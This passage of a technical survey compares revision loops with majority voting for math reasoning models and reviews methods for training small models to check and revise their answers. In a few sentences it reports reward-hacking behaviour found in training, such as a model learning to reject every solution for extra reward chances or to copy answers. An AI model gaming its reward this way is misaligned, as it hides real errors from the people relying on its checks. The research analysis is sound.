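| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | HMMT | 53.2 | 58.3 | 61.5 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | AIME 2025 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | HMMT | 58.0 | 70.0 | 77.1 |

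The gain over a single pass holds up well. On AIME 2025 the 8B model improved by 10.4 points, close to the 9.0 that Liu and colleagues measured, and both other models improved on both tests. The advantage over voting is smaller and depends on the model. It is large for the 7B model and negligible for the 8B model on HMMT, while the 4B model did slightly worse than voting on the AIME. One run of 32 rounds takes 65 calls, about as many as voting.

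Zhang, Duan and colleagues stress that the loop is unstable. With the 8B model on AIME 2025, the standard deviation between runs was 2.8 points, a little under one problem out of 30. When the token limit was reduced to 36,000, the standard deviation rose to 4.2 points and average accuracy fell from 85.8% to 82.1%. The 7B model lost less than half a point under the reduced limit, so the 8B model apparently needs the long calls more. They also report that Knowledge Flow, another loop from 2025, beat a vote over 64 passes with 120B and 235B models but not with a 4B or 20B model.

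A reliable check can greatly shorten the loop. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that pairs a model with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. With a 7B model, the system averaged about one round on AIME 2025 problems, two on AIME 2026 and three on HMMT 2026, counting the first attempt as a round. The maximum for any problem was ten. The 7B model is newer and probably stronger than the 8B one, so the check probably doesn't account for all of the difference from 80 rounds.

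Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, studied why long loops stop improving. They ran three kinds of loop, including Self-Refine, with models of 8, 12 and 120 billion parameters on two sets of competition mathematics problems and a set of games. They grouped drafts with similar meaning to look for attractors, which are sets of answers that a run rarely leaves. On average, 53.8% of runs reached an attractor within the first four drafts. The figure was 71.4% for the 8B model, Granite 4.1, running Self-Refine on IMO-AnswerBench.

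An attractor is harmless if it contains the correct answer, as the attractors in most late runs on the hexagon problem presumably did. But runs on the same question can end in different attractors. Among pairs of Granite runs that both ended in attractors, 28.1% had one run in an attractor with only wrong answers and the other in an attractor that included a correct answer. This is a good reason to start many runs and vote, as Liu and colleagues did, instead of extending a single run. It also suggests that the slow climb on the pentagon problem is unusual.

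Switching randomly between models from one call to the next reduced the share of early attractors by 21.2 points on average, but also made runs more likely to abandon correct answers. The gains were weakest when the mixture contained only the 8B and 12B models. Without switching, a loop did not consistently solve more problems than 60 independent attempts, even counting every problem it solved at any point.

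## Revising compared with sampling again at equal cost

The 80-round experiment used about 80 times as many calls as the vote it beat, and using those calls for fresh attempts might have worked as well. With a fixed amount of computation for one problem, a program can revise a solution or start over many times and take a vote. Published results differ on which works better, mostly because teams measure computation differently and let each attempt run for different lengths.

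### What counts as equal

The simplest way to match computation is to count model calls. A run of three rounds takes seven calls, so the fair comparison is with a vote over seven independent passes. But calls differ in length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Refine*, found that their 7B model wrote an average of 13,232 tokens per AIME 2024 problem when it started from scratch and 8,878 when given four earlier solutions. Matching the number of calls therefore tends to give the fresh attempts more computation.

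Counting the tokens a model writes removes that advantage but leaves out the tokens it reads. The model must read the problem, the draft and often a report before it writes a revision. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, but far less time, because the hardware can process a whole prompt at once. Some teams count floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), which include both reading and writing.

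Ranking the methods by waiting time can reverse the order again. Independent passes finish sooner than a revision loop if there are enough graphics cards to run them all at once. On a single card that handles a few passes at a time, some of the passes needed for the vote have to wait, and a method with fewer or shorter calls may finish first.

### Revision ahead in 43 of 45 settings

The most lopsided result in favor of revision comes from Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*. They ran five open models, the smallest with 20 billion parameters, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a set of graduate-level science questions. On one side, a model worked through 3, 6 or 9 steps, each building on the previous ones. On the other, it made the same number of independent attempts and took a majority vote. Revision won 43 of the 45 comparisons, tied one and lost one by half a point. These are the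 AIME 2025 scores (in percent) with six steps or six attempts:

| Model | Six revision steps | Vote over six attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 66.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.7 | 30.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.3 | 43.3 |

Every step and every attempt had a limit of 4,096 tokens, less than a third of what the 7B model above needed for an average AIME solution. An independent attempt that reaches the limit has no answer, so the program leaves it out of the vote. A revision step that reaches the limit loses much less, because the next step receives the earlier reasoning along with a prompt that begins "Wait, continue your analysis". Six steps can then work as one attempt of up to 24,576 tokens. To that extent, the experiment compares one long attempt with six short ones and provides little evidence on whether revising a finished solution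 beats starting again.

The low voting scores fit this explanation. Komiyama and colleagues estimated that GPT-OSS-20B would reach 90.0% on the same exam with unlimited votes, 43 points above its score with six. Extra votes alone could hardly account for so large a gap. A lower reasoning setting or the compressed 4-bit version of the model may account for some of it.

The paper's efficiency figure is inconsistent with the 24,576 tokens that each side supposedly used in full. The paper reports an average accuracy of 58.7% with six steps and an efficiency of 13.8 points per thousand tokens, which implies about 4,300 tokens per problem, or a sixth of that total. If the average step really took about 700 tokens, the limit would seldom have mattered and the low scores would need another explanation.

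The AIME tests are also small, with 30 problems each, and the team used a single random seed. In nine of the 30 AIME comparisons, the two methods differed by at most two problems. The Qwen models' leads of 5 to 14 problems are too large to be chance, but GPT-OSS-20B's lead in the table is only four problems. That lead also depends on how the program picks the answer. When Sharma and Chopra applied seven voting rules to the model's six revision steps, it scored between 46.7% and 50.0%, about the same as with independent attempts.

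A further test on the science questions controlled length better by forcing Qwen3-30B to use its whole budget, which ranged from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question. Revision led by 6.6 to 8.9 points at every budget. This is decent evidence for one model on multiple-choice questions.

Sharma and Chopra's preferred voting rule gives more weight to answers the model wrote with more confidence. It raised the score of independent attempts by 0.5 to 3.4 points, or one problem on the AIME. Althoubi tested confidence weighting over 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

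### Tests that favored fresh attempts

In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran a similar comparison without a limit on thinking. They drew 64 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem, took votes over random subsets, and compared the results with chains of eight successive solutions. Voting did better for Qwen3-14B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

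The team then looked for the cause of the gap. Voting over the solutions in a chain didn't help, and even a perfect judge, which picks a correct solution whenever the chain contains one, didn't close the gap. Long prompts weren't the cause either. Gemini's accuracy on programming problems was 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of the problem and 62.2% without it.

A lack of variety remained. With earlier solutions in the prompt, the models generated much less reasoning and tended to write nearly the same solution again. On one problem, Qwen3-14B had to count triples of numbers whose cubes sum to a multiple of 3⁷. Its solution treated such sums as spread evenly over all remainders, which gives 3¹¹ triples and the answer 147, but the correct answer is 735. The seventh and eighth solutions in the chain repeat this argument almost word for word. The 8B model also failed to solve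 this problem in the 80-round experiment.

Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of solutions, but the chains used fewer tokens because their thinking was shorter. At equal tokens the gap would probably be narrower. Their chains also had no separate checking step. The model was only asked to answer again, or to find problems and improve its answer. Simply asking it to answer again worked better on the AIME, and showing it only its latest solution worked slightly better than showing it all of them.

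*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) makes the most careful comparison by tokens for models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, a control that Huang and colleagues had called for in 2023. The study tested Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH500. Mirzaei drew 16 solutions per question and used them to calculate a curve of accuracy against tokens for votes over 1 to 16 solutions. The study then compared each rival method with the curve at the number of tokens that method used, including all those used for criticism.

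None of the methods reliably beat voting over repeated samples in 36 comparisons. In all 18 comparisons where a model checked its own work, it scored below voting, and in ten of these it was clearly worse. At 7B, Self-Refine and a similar method that forces three retries were still 3.6 to 10.1 points below the voting curve.

Mirzaei also tested the effect of judgment on its own. The model wrote eight solutions, and the final answer was either the one it judged best or the most common one. At 1.5B parameters, using the most common answer scored 8.0 points higher on one benchmark and 11.3 on the other. At 7B, the differences were 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. So larger models were better at choosing, but revising still gained too little to justify the compute it used.

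One method in the study, Reflexion, retries only if the model judges its own answer wrong. The 1.5B model judged every answer correct, so Reflexion never retried and amounted to a single pass. It scored well relative to the compute it used because it used so little.

These Qwen2.5 models write short derivations, and every call had a limit of 1,024 tokens, so the results are strong evidence about small models like these but weaker evidence about models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens.

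### What training changes

Training can make revision more effective in small models. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, used reinforcement learning to train one model to solve problems and check its own solutions, revising only when the check reports an error. With a trained 1.5B model on MATH500, they compared majority votes over solutions that had gone through one round of checking and possible revision with majority votes over about twice as many independent solutions. Eight solutions that had gone through this round beat even 32 independent ones.

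That 2-to-1 rule counts a revision for every solution but leaves out the checks. The trained model's error rates allow a better count. The model solves 62.2% of the problems at the first attempt, and its check rejects 8.8% of correct solutions and 65.8% of wrong ones, so about 30% of solutions go to revision. Generating eight solutions, checking each one and revising two or three takes roughly 18 calls, still far fewer than 32.

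The result holds for a model trained on problems from the same collection as the test. Before this training, a revision lowered the 1.5B model's average from 53.2% to 52.4%. Later rounds added much less than the first.

Wang and colleagues measured the value of revision separately from the value of extra samples. A model writes four solutions, reads all four, and writes a new one. The refinement gap is the accuracy of the new solution minus the accuracy of a majority vote over the same four. If the gap is zero, revising was no more accurate than voting, which needs no extra model call.

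Across models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the gap between revising and voting grew with size, and the team places the change from low to high gain at about 14 billion. The gap had little to do with how well a model solved problems. A 7B reasoning model that solved 54.4% of AIME 2024 in a single pass had an average gap of −0.8 points. The boundary isn't sharp, since the untrained Qwen2.5-14B did no better by revising than by voting on either AIME.

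The team then trained a 7B model on solutions a larger model wrote after reading the 7B model's attempts. The table gives the gap in points before and after this training. The last column compares the trained model's revised solution with a vote over five solutions, with both using five calls. OlympiadBench is a set of competition problems with exact answers.

| Benchmark | Gap before training | Gap after training | Lead over a vote of five |
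|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | −1.1 | +6.0 | +5.3 |
| AIME 2025 | +1.7 | +5.0 | +3.4 |
| AMC 2022 and 2023 | −0.2 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| MATH500 | −0.7 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| OlympiadBench | +0.3 | +2.7 | +2.2 |

The gains from revision are largest on the hardest exams, where votes most often fail. When only one of the four AIME 2024 solutions was correct, the revised solution was correct 60.2% of the time and the vote 18.8%. When all four were wrong, a vote could not succeed, but the revised solution was still correct 5.9% of the time.

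A controller outside the model can also help, as MarkovScale's scorer did. *CoRefine* (2026) describes one that uses confidence to decide whether to stop or keep revising, with an average of 2.7 iterations per problem. A version that explores a tree of revisions reached 82.7% with an 8B DeepSeek model on the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament problems, compared with 69.3% for a vote over 512 passes. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that revision gave the most accuracy per unit of computation in smaller models, but small models also use less computation per token, which by itself raises that ratio.

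### When more votes stop helping

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) works out when a vote over many attempts beats one attempt with the same total budget. In its model, attempts at the same problem fail independently, at a rate specific to that problem. Errors are still correlated over a whole benchmark, because attempts tend to fail together on the hard problems.

As the number of attempts grows, a majority vote gets every problem with a failure rate below one half right and every problem above one half wrong. Its error rate therefore levels off at F, the share of problems that the model fails more often than not. The error rate of a single attempt that uses as much thinking as all the voting attempts combined also levels off, at some value E. With enough total thinking, voting is more accurate than the single long attempt if F is smaller than E, and less accurate if F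 is larger.

In their example, an ordinary attempt fails 16.1% of the time, and unlimited thinking reduces this to 8%. If all attempts share a single outcome with probability ρ and are otherwise independent, the error from voting levels off at ρ × 16.1% as attempts are added. This limit equals 8% when ρ is 0.497. Voting beat longer thinking at every number of attempts they plotted when ρ was 0.2, but lost when ρ was 0.5.

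The correlation between pairs of attempts doesn't determine F, however. For an average failure rate ε below one half and a pairwise correlation ρ, Anchan and Sen prove only an upper limit:

F ≤ ρε(1 − ε) / (ρε(1 − ε) + (½ − ε)²).

With the 16.1% failure rate and a correlation of 0.2, the limit is about 19%, while the shared-outcome example gives 3.2%. Voting can therefore do far better or far worse than the long attempt's 8% at the same measured correlation. *Odds Law* (2026) shows in a related theorem that if every problem has a failure rate below one half, correlation slows the vote's convergence to the right answers but doesn't prevent it.

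These theorems require a correct answer to win more than half of the votes, so voting on the AIME can do better than F suggests. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) covers the version where the most common answer wins, and there accuracy converges to the share of problems on which the model's most frequent answer is correct. The two versions probably differ less for reasoning models. Althoubi found that turning on reasoning cut the number of distinct answers to open-ended questions to 43–65% of its previous level, so wrong votes are less scattered.

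The 80-round experiment had no baseline that used the same amount of compute. Going by this result, though, a vote over many more samples would only have produced the answer that single passes give most often.

The long attempt in the theorem never gets worse with more thinking, but a loop can get worse with more rounds. A loop's equivalent of E is one minus its long-run accuracy, which may be higher than the error of a single pass.

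### Switching between revision and fresh attempts

*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that divides a budget between revising solutions and sampling new ones. A program draws four solutions and revises each one with a fixed prompt, which asks for a corrected solution, or an exact copy if nothing needs correcting. The revisions use no randomness, so once one returns its input unchanged, all later ones would too. The program then counts that solution's answer as a vote and replaces the solution with a new, independent one. It stops when the budget runs out.

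An unchanged solution can still be wrong, but it shows that further revision is pointless, so the rule doesn't need a reliable check of correctness. Detecting this takes little time because the program can test 32 tokens of the old solution at once. Copying a 512-token solution takes 17 steps instead of 513, though the amount of arithmetic is about the same.

On MATH500, a 7B Qwen2.5-Math model scored the same with this method as with a majority vote, but the two differed on other measures of resource use. The waiting times come from a smaller test at half the budget, where the two methods also tied.

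| Per question | Switching method | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Votes collected | 15 | 93 |
| Tokens written | 18,200 | 46,700 |
| Computation (trillion operations) | 789 | 781 |
| Median wait on one graphics card | 78.5 seconds | 176.5 seconds |

Voting was slow because the program drew its samples in a few queues. When Bilal and colleagues gave both methods the same number of consecutive steps, voting matched the switching method's accuracy with less than half the computation.

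At equal computation, the two methods also tied on AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. Voting scored higher on OlympiadBench (49.9% to 47.6%) and AIME 2025 (25.3% to 18.0%). The scores are low because the team used models that lacked long reasoning or had it switched off. Most of the benefit came from the fresh solutions, which added 3 to 6 points, while revising the original four added at most 2.5.

On one MATH500 problem, revision corrected an error that voting did not. The problem asks for the type of curve given by (x/2 − 3)² + y² = 10, which is an ellipse. Of 61 samples, 34 answered circle and 27 answered ellipse, so the vote was wrong. One solution revised by the switching method still ended with "circle" after two revisions, even though its text had by then derived (x − 6)² + 4y² = 40 and identified it as an ellipse. The third revision corrected the ending, and the fourth changed nothing. The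 method's final vote was 13 to 5 for ellipse.

To predict when revision helps, the team used net repair, the number of answers that revision fixes minus the number it spoils, divided by the number of revisions. In terms of the earlier formula, it is (1 − p)b − pa, where p is the share of correct drafts. It is positive exactly when p is below the long-run accuracy. The switching method beat voting by 1.3 points on average in settings where net repair was above 0.25%, but lost to voting by 8.7 points where net repair was negative.

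The form of the revision made a large difference. With the single revision prompt, the 7B model fixed 663 wrong answers on MATH500 and made 357 correct ones wrong. With a separate critique followed by a correction, which is closer to the loops in earlier sections, it fixed 244 and spoiled 258. Smaller models can do much worse. Qwen3.5-2B often replaced a full solution with a bare answer, and the switching method fell 15 to 24 points behind voting on MATH500 and AMC 2023. The method's largest leads, 7.0 and 14.5 points with a Gemma model, came only from revisions that put the final answer in the required box.

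### Which to choose

A model of 7 billion parameters or fewer that has not been trained to revise should normally sample new answers and vote on them, as long as its attempts finish within the token limit and the answers are easy to tally. One round of revision on a few hundred problems with known answers is enough to measure net repair (wrong answers fixed minus right answers broken) for a particular model and prompt. Even if net repair is slightly positive, revising may not be worthwhile, because each revision uses tokens that could go toward another answer in the vote.

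Revision is better than sampling again when attempts keep getting cut off at the length limit, although raising the limit may work just as well. It is also better for models trained to revise, and for problems where the most common answer is wrong. Because you can't tell from the vote tally which problems these are, it makes sense to split the budget between sampling enough independent solutions for a vote and revising each one once or twice.

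## Training small models to check and revise

Training can improve a revision loop in three ways. It can make the model's first answers better, increase the share of wrong answers fixed in each round (the improvement probability), or reduce the share of correct answers made wrong in each round (the degradation probability). Better first answers help just as much without a loop, so they don't show that a model has learned to revise. Many papers report one score that combines all three effects.

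### Why training on first answers does not teach revision

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding one answer per problem. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes, say, eight answers to a problem, and a program gives each correct one a reward of 1 and each wrong one a 0. To score each answer, the program subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight are correct, each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all eight are wrong, or all eight correct, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

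Training that rewards only a model's first answer gives it no reward for revising that answer well. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose size is undisclosed, in this way. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 52.6% to 61.8%, but fell to 59.4% when they asked the trained model to revise its answers.

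Such training can also make a model more likely to repeat its wrong answers. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the team behind the 80-round experiment) let a model try each problem up to five times, with the message "try again" after every wrong answer. When a model trained on single answers failed all five times, it gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70% of cases. Released models showed the same tendency. Training with a variant of GRPO cut the share of distinct answers from 38.0% to 15.4% in a 1.5B model.

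Reinforcement learning probably makes models repeat answers by concentrating probability on a few of them. If a model gives one particular answer 90% of the time, two independent tries agree at least 81% of the time, whether or not that answer is correct. If it spreads its tries evenly over five answers, two tries agree only 20% of the time. This explains repeats between independent attempts, but a model that reads its old answer in the prompt may have further reasons to repeat it.

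### Why a reward for the second answer can teach copying

As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues had a model answer twice during training and rewarded the second answer. Both answers improved, but the gap between them didn't widen, because the model soon stopped changing its answer.

Copying its first answers would give the untrained model a large, easy gain. Those answers were correct 52.6% of the time, but revision fixed about 10% of the wrong ones and spoiled 30% of the correct ones, leaving 41.4% correct. Always repeating the first answer would therefore gain 11.2 points. Revising as well as the team's final model, which fixed 14.5% of wrong answers and spoiled 2.3% of correct ones, would add only another 5.7 points and is much harder to learn. Once the model always copies, it no longer produces successful revisions that training could reinforce.

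Supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts, had similar problems. The team paired the model's wrong solutions with correct ones to the same problems and trained it to revise the wrong solution into the correct one. The model got better at fixing the mistakes in these pairs but worse at fixing its own, which changed during training. The team then added examples in which a correct answer stays correct. After that, accuracy was 55.0% both before and after revision, and no answer changed from wrong to correct or from correct to wrong.

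The team's solution, called SCoRe, has two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer, while a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the untrained model, so the model can't increase its reward by improving its first answer and then copying it. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the first and second answers. The table gives the total reward, with α set to 2 for illustration.

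| First answer | Second answer | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | correct | 1 | 3 |
| correct | correct | 2 | 2 |
| correct | wrong | 1 | −1 |

With the bonus, correcting a wrong first answer earns more reward than answering correctly both times, so a model could in principle earn more by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. That apparently didn't happen, since first answers were 60.0% correct both with the bonus and in a run without it.

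SCoRe reached 64.4% after revision, 23.0 points above the untrained model's revised answers. Most of that gain, 14.4 points, came from no longer spoiling correct answers. Better first answers added 7.4 points, and additional fixes added only 1.2. The model trained on first answers alone scored 61.8% without any revision, so the second call added 2.6 points.

### Worked examples first, reinforcement learning second

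Later methods for small models often begin with worked examples, so that the model knows what a check and a revision look like before reinforcement learning starts. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R*, built their examples from 12,000 training problems in the MATH collection:

1. The model writes five solutions to each problem, and a program marks them against the answer key.
2. GPT-4 writes checks of these solutions, under instructions to verify the answer without solving the problem again. GPT-4o polishes each check and adds a verdict. The team discards checks whose verdict is wrong.
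3. A program joins the pieces into a single text with one to four attempts. A check that rejects the attempt follows each wrong solution, and the last solution is always correct. Problems that the model seldom solves get more attempts.
4. Supervised training teaches the model to write the checks and the final solution. It skips the wrong solutions, so the model doesn't learn to produce them.
5. Reinforcement learning continues from there, on about 10,000 problems.

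The last step has two versions. In the outcome version, a program gives the whole text +1 if the last solution is correct and −1 if it isn't, then subtracts the average reward of the other samples for the same problem. The update raises or lowers the probability of the text based on the result. In the process version, the program gives each solution +1 or −1 depending on whether it is correct, and each check +1 or −1 depending on whether its verdict is right. It then compares each reward with the average for steps with the same history, such as all second attempts that follow a wrong solution and a check that caught it.

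Ma and colleagues chose checks that don't re-solve the problem because these caught more errors. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they caught 68.0% of wrong first answers, compared with 56.7% for checks that re-solved the problem. But they accepted fewer correct answers, 82.8% compared with 91.2%.

The supervised stage alone, with 3,111 examples, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 51.0% to 81.6%. The starting score is for the base model, which has had no training in following instructions. Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scores 83.2%. When Ma and colleagues trained the base model on an equal amount of long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, it reached 80.2% without any specific training in checking. Most of the 30-point gain therefore reflects a base model learning to answer in the expected way.

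Revision contributed nothing to that rise. The supervised model fixed 6.52% of its wrong first answers and spoiled 1.96% of its correct ones. Among the 500 problems, these rates match 6 of 92 and 8 of 408, so 81.6% of its first answers were already correct. After outcome-based reinforcement learning, the rates match 12 of 88 and 4 of 412, which gives a first-answer accuracy of 82.4%, and the final score was 84.4%. (In both cases, the counts give a final score two problems below the reported one.) Reinforcement learning doubled the fixes and halved the spoiled answers, but the numbers are small.

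*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* describes SPOC, a similar method that needs no stronger model to write the checks. The model compares a solution with a correct one that it wrote itself and explains any error in at most two sentences. The team gave accepted and rejected solutions about equal weight in the examples, which made the model's checks more accurate. In the reinforcement learning stage, each correct solution and each check with the right verdict receives a reward of 1.

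With Llama-3.1-8B, SPOC raised MATH500 accuracy from 52.2% to 61.0%. Better first answers account for 6.8 of the 8.8 points. The model's check rejected 164 of the 500 first solutions, but only 108 led to a second attempt, perhaps because the others reached the 6,144-token limit. In those second attempts, the model corrected 18 of 79 wrong solutions and made 8 of 29 correct ones wrong. Only 18 of the remaining 195 wrong solutions went through a second revision, and further rounds left accuracy at about 61%.

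SPOC's largest reported gain is misleading. With SPOC training, an 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from 62.6% to 87.2% on MATH500 and from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024. But the lower scores came from running the model in the standard Llama chat format. In the format DeepSeek designed for it, the model averages 88.9% and 48.3% without SPOC training, so the training mostly recovered accuracy lost to the wrong format.

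ReVISE (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses preference learning instead of reinforcement learning, training the model on pairs of a better and a worse text. After each answer, the model writes a marker that either ends its reply or starts a revision. The first stage teaches it to prefer ending after a correct answer and revising after a wrong one. In the second stage, the preferred text after a wrong answer also contains the reference solution. An 8B Llama base model trained this way scored 33.6% on MATH500, against 30.8% for the best supervised alternative. The main results cover only final answers, so the gain could come from better first answers, more wrong answers corrected, or fewer correct answers made wrong.

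### Rewarding the verdict

PAG, the method of Jiang and colleagues, starts directly from an instruction-trained model and uses no worked examples. For each training problem:

1. The model writes a solution, which earns 1 if it is correct.
2. The model checks the solution, and the check earns 1 if its verdict is right.
3. If the check accepts the solution, the attempt ends. Otherwise the model writes a second solution, which earns 1 if it is correct, plus or minus a bonus like SCoRe's.
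4. The update credits each step with its own reward only. It uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that compares each reward with the one it expected, and it scales the rewards for solutions and checks separately.

Each step had to be credited separately. When Jiang and colleagues let rewards for the second solution count towards the check before it, the model learned to reject every solution, because each rejection gave it another chance to earn a reward.

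A model that revises only rejected solutions gains little by copying them. About 82% of the solutions that the trained 1.5B model revises are wrong, so copying one would earn a reward less than one time in five. In a version that revised every answer, the model soon went back to copying.

The team also trained the same models on single answers, which makes it possible to see what practice in revision adds. These are MATH500 accuracies in percent:

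| Training | 1.5B Qwen2.5, first answer | 1.5B Qwen2.5, final answer | 8B Llama 3, first answer | 8B Llama 3, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 52.4 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Single answers | 61.6 | 62.4 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| Two answers, no check | 62.1 | 64.0 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| PAG | 62.2 | 65.2 | 35.1 | 36.7 |

For the 1.5B model, PAG's first answers are only 0.6 points better than those from ordinary training, and most of its advantage comes from revision. For the 8B model, more than half of the advantage comes from the first answer. Revision raised the AIME scores of a 7B model trained with PAG from 16.6% to 18.4% on the 2024 problems and from 11.4% to 15.1% on the 2025 problems. Before training, revision added less than a point on either exam.

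Chen and colleagues rewarded the model only for judging answers, not for solving problems. At each training step, the model answers 128 problems eight times each, and a program marks the answers. The program throws out malformed and overlong answers, along with every problem on which all eight answers are wrong. From the rest it picks 128 answers to a wide range of problems, half of them correct. The model judges each one, and GRPO updates it using a reward for correct verdicts.

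A model trained this way solved problems about as well as one rewarded only for correct answers. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy, trained to answer | Accuracy, trained to check | Tokens, trained to answer | Tokens, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

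The models trained to answer are a weak baseline on some of the benchmarks. On MATH500, Chen and colleagues' 7B model scored 70.9% after training to answer and 74.7% after training to check. Jiang and colleagues measured 76.0% for the same model with no further training, and 79.5% after training it to answer problems from the same collection. On AIME 2024, both of Chen and colleagues' versions beat the model with no further training, scoring 16.3% and 19.4% against 11.1%. The two teams' prompts and settings may differ, so these comparisons are rough.

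Chen and colleagues compare majority votes by the 1.5B model before and after training. On MATH500, the vote was right on 52.2% of problems before training, 54.2% after training to answer and 55.2% after training to check. On OlympiadBench, the figures were 22.4%, 23.4% and 25.8%. Learning to check seems to help a small model solve problems, by about three points in these votes.

Their explanation is that a model that recognizes errors can catch them while it is still writing. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue from there. The model trained to check recovered much more often than either the untrained model or the one trained to answer.

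A simpler explanation is that checkers tend to solve the problem themselves, as Zhou and colleagues observed. Ma and colleagues asked four larger models to verify answers without solving the problems again, but the models solved them anyway in 39 to 56 of 100 cases. Rewarding the right verdict then partly rewards the right solution. Both explanations could be true. The shorter solutions are harder to interpret, because training to answer may have lengthened solutions more than training to check shortened them.

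Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best averages for the 1.5B and 7B models, 22.7% and 40.3%. For the 3B model, alternating and training only to check gave nearly equal averages.

### Training on earlier attempts

A third group of methods puts the model's earlier attempts into the prompt during training and rewards only correct answers. Jiao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkTwice*, do this with two GRPO updates per batch of problems:

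```
repeat:
    take a batch of problems
    write several solutions to each; reward 1 if correct, 0 if wrong
    update the model on these solutions
    for each problem, pick one of its solutions at random
    write several revisions of it; reward 1 if correct, 0 if wrong
    update the model on these revisions
```

The revision prompt contains the problem, the chosen solution and a general instruction to review and improve that solution. It doesn't indicate whether the solution is correct, so the model has to work that out, as it would in a real loop. The training data are ordinary MATH problems with answers. Training Qwen3-4B for 300 steps took 9.4 hours on two GPUs, 3% longer than plain GRPO.

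Jiao and colleagues report pass@4, the chance that at least one of four answers is correct. Pass@4 is higher than single-pass accuracy. The table shows pass@4 as a percentage before and after one revision.

| Model | Training | AIME, first answers | AIME, revised | Five benchmarks, first answers | Five benchmarks, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 29.2 | 45.3 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
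| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 39.1 | 48.9 | 62.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | ThinkTwice | 44.1 | 60.4 | 65.6 | 71.9 |
| OLMo3-7B | none | 32.8 | 39.3 | 58.7 | 63.4 |
| OLMo3-7B | GRPO | 39.4 | 46.0 | 62.5 | 66.1 |
| OLMo3-7B | ThinkTwice | 39.2 | 49.3 | 64.2 | 69.4 |

ThinkTwice raised the Qwen model's first-answer score on the AIME by 15 points and preserved the gain from revision, which was 16.1 points before training and 16.3 after. Plain GRPO raised the first-answer score by 10 points but cut the gain from revision to about 10. With OLMo, ThinkTwice's first answers on the AIME were no better than GRPO's, so its whole lead came from revision.

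The large gain for an untrained model is unusual, and part of it may come from letting the model write more. Jiao and colleagues list completing unfinished solutions among the typical repairs. Pass@4 also misses some of the damage from revision. If two of four answers are correct and revision spoils one, the score doesn't change.

On the training problems, the share of correct solutions that revision made wrong fell almost to zero in the second half of training, and ThinkTwice fixed more wrong solutions than GRPO throughout. It isn't clear why ThinkTwice avoided the copying that Kumar and colleagues saw, but one possible reason is that it compares revisions within a group. If every revision in a group is a copy, all get the same reward and the update does nothing, so copying is reinforced only when other revisions in the group make a correct answer wrong.

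The "try again" method of Liu, Wang and colleagues makes the task easier by telling the model when it is wrong. During training, the prompt lists all earlier attempts, each followed by "try again", and the episode ends at the first correct answer. Each extra turn multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor below 1, which favours early success. A penalty of λ(1 − E/T) discourages repeated answers, where E is the number of different answers in T turns and λ sets the strength. The penalty is 0.8λ for five identical answers and zero for five different ones.

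This training improved the chance of success within five turns by up to 14% over training on single answers, mainly in tests with a 3B Qwen2.5 model. But a self-checking loop has no answer key, so it may ask the model to revise an answer that is already correct. The model never sees that case in this training, so it doesn't learn to keep a correct answer. The method can raise the improvement probability, but it may not lower the degradation probability, and lowering that was the main source of SCoRe's gain.

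### Separating better answers from better revision

Four of the methods have enough data to separate the effects at least roughly. The table shows MATH500 results in percent. The S2R row for Qwen2-7B shows results with process rewards, and its first-answer figure was reconstructed in a similar way to the earlier one.

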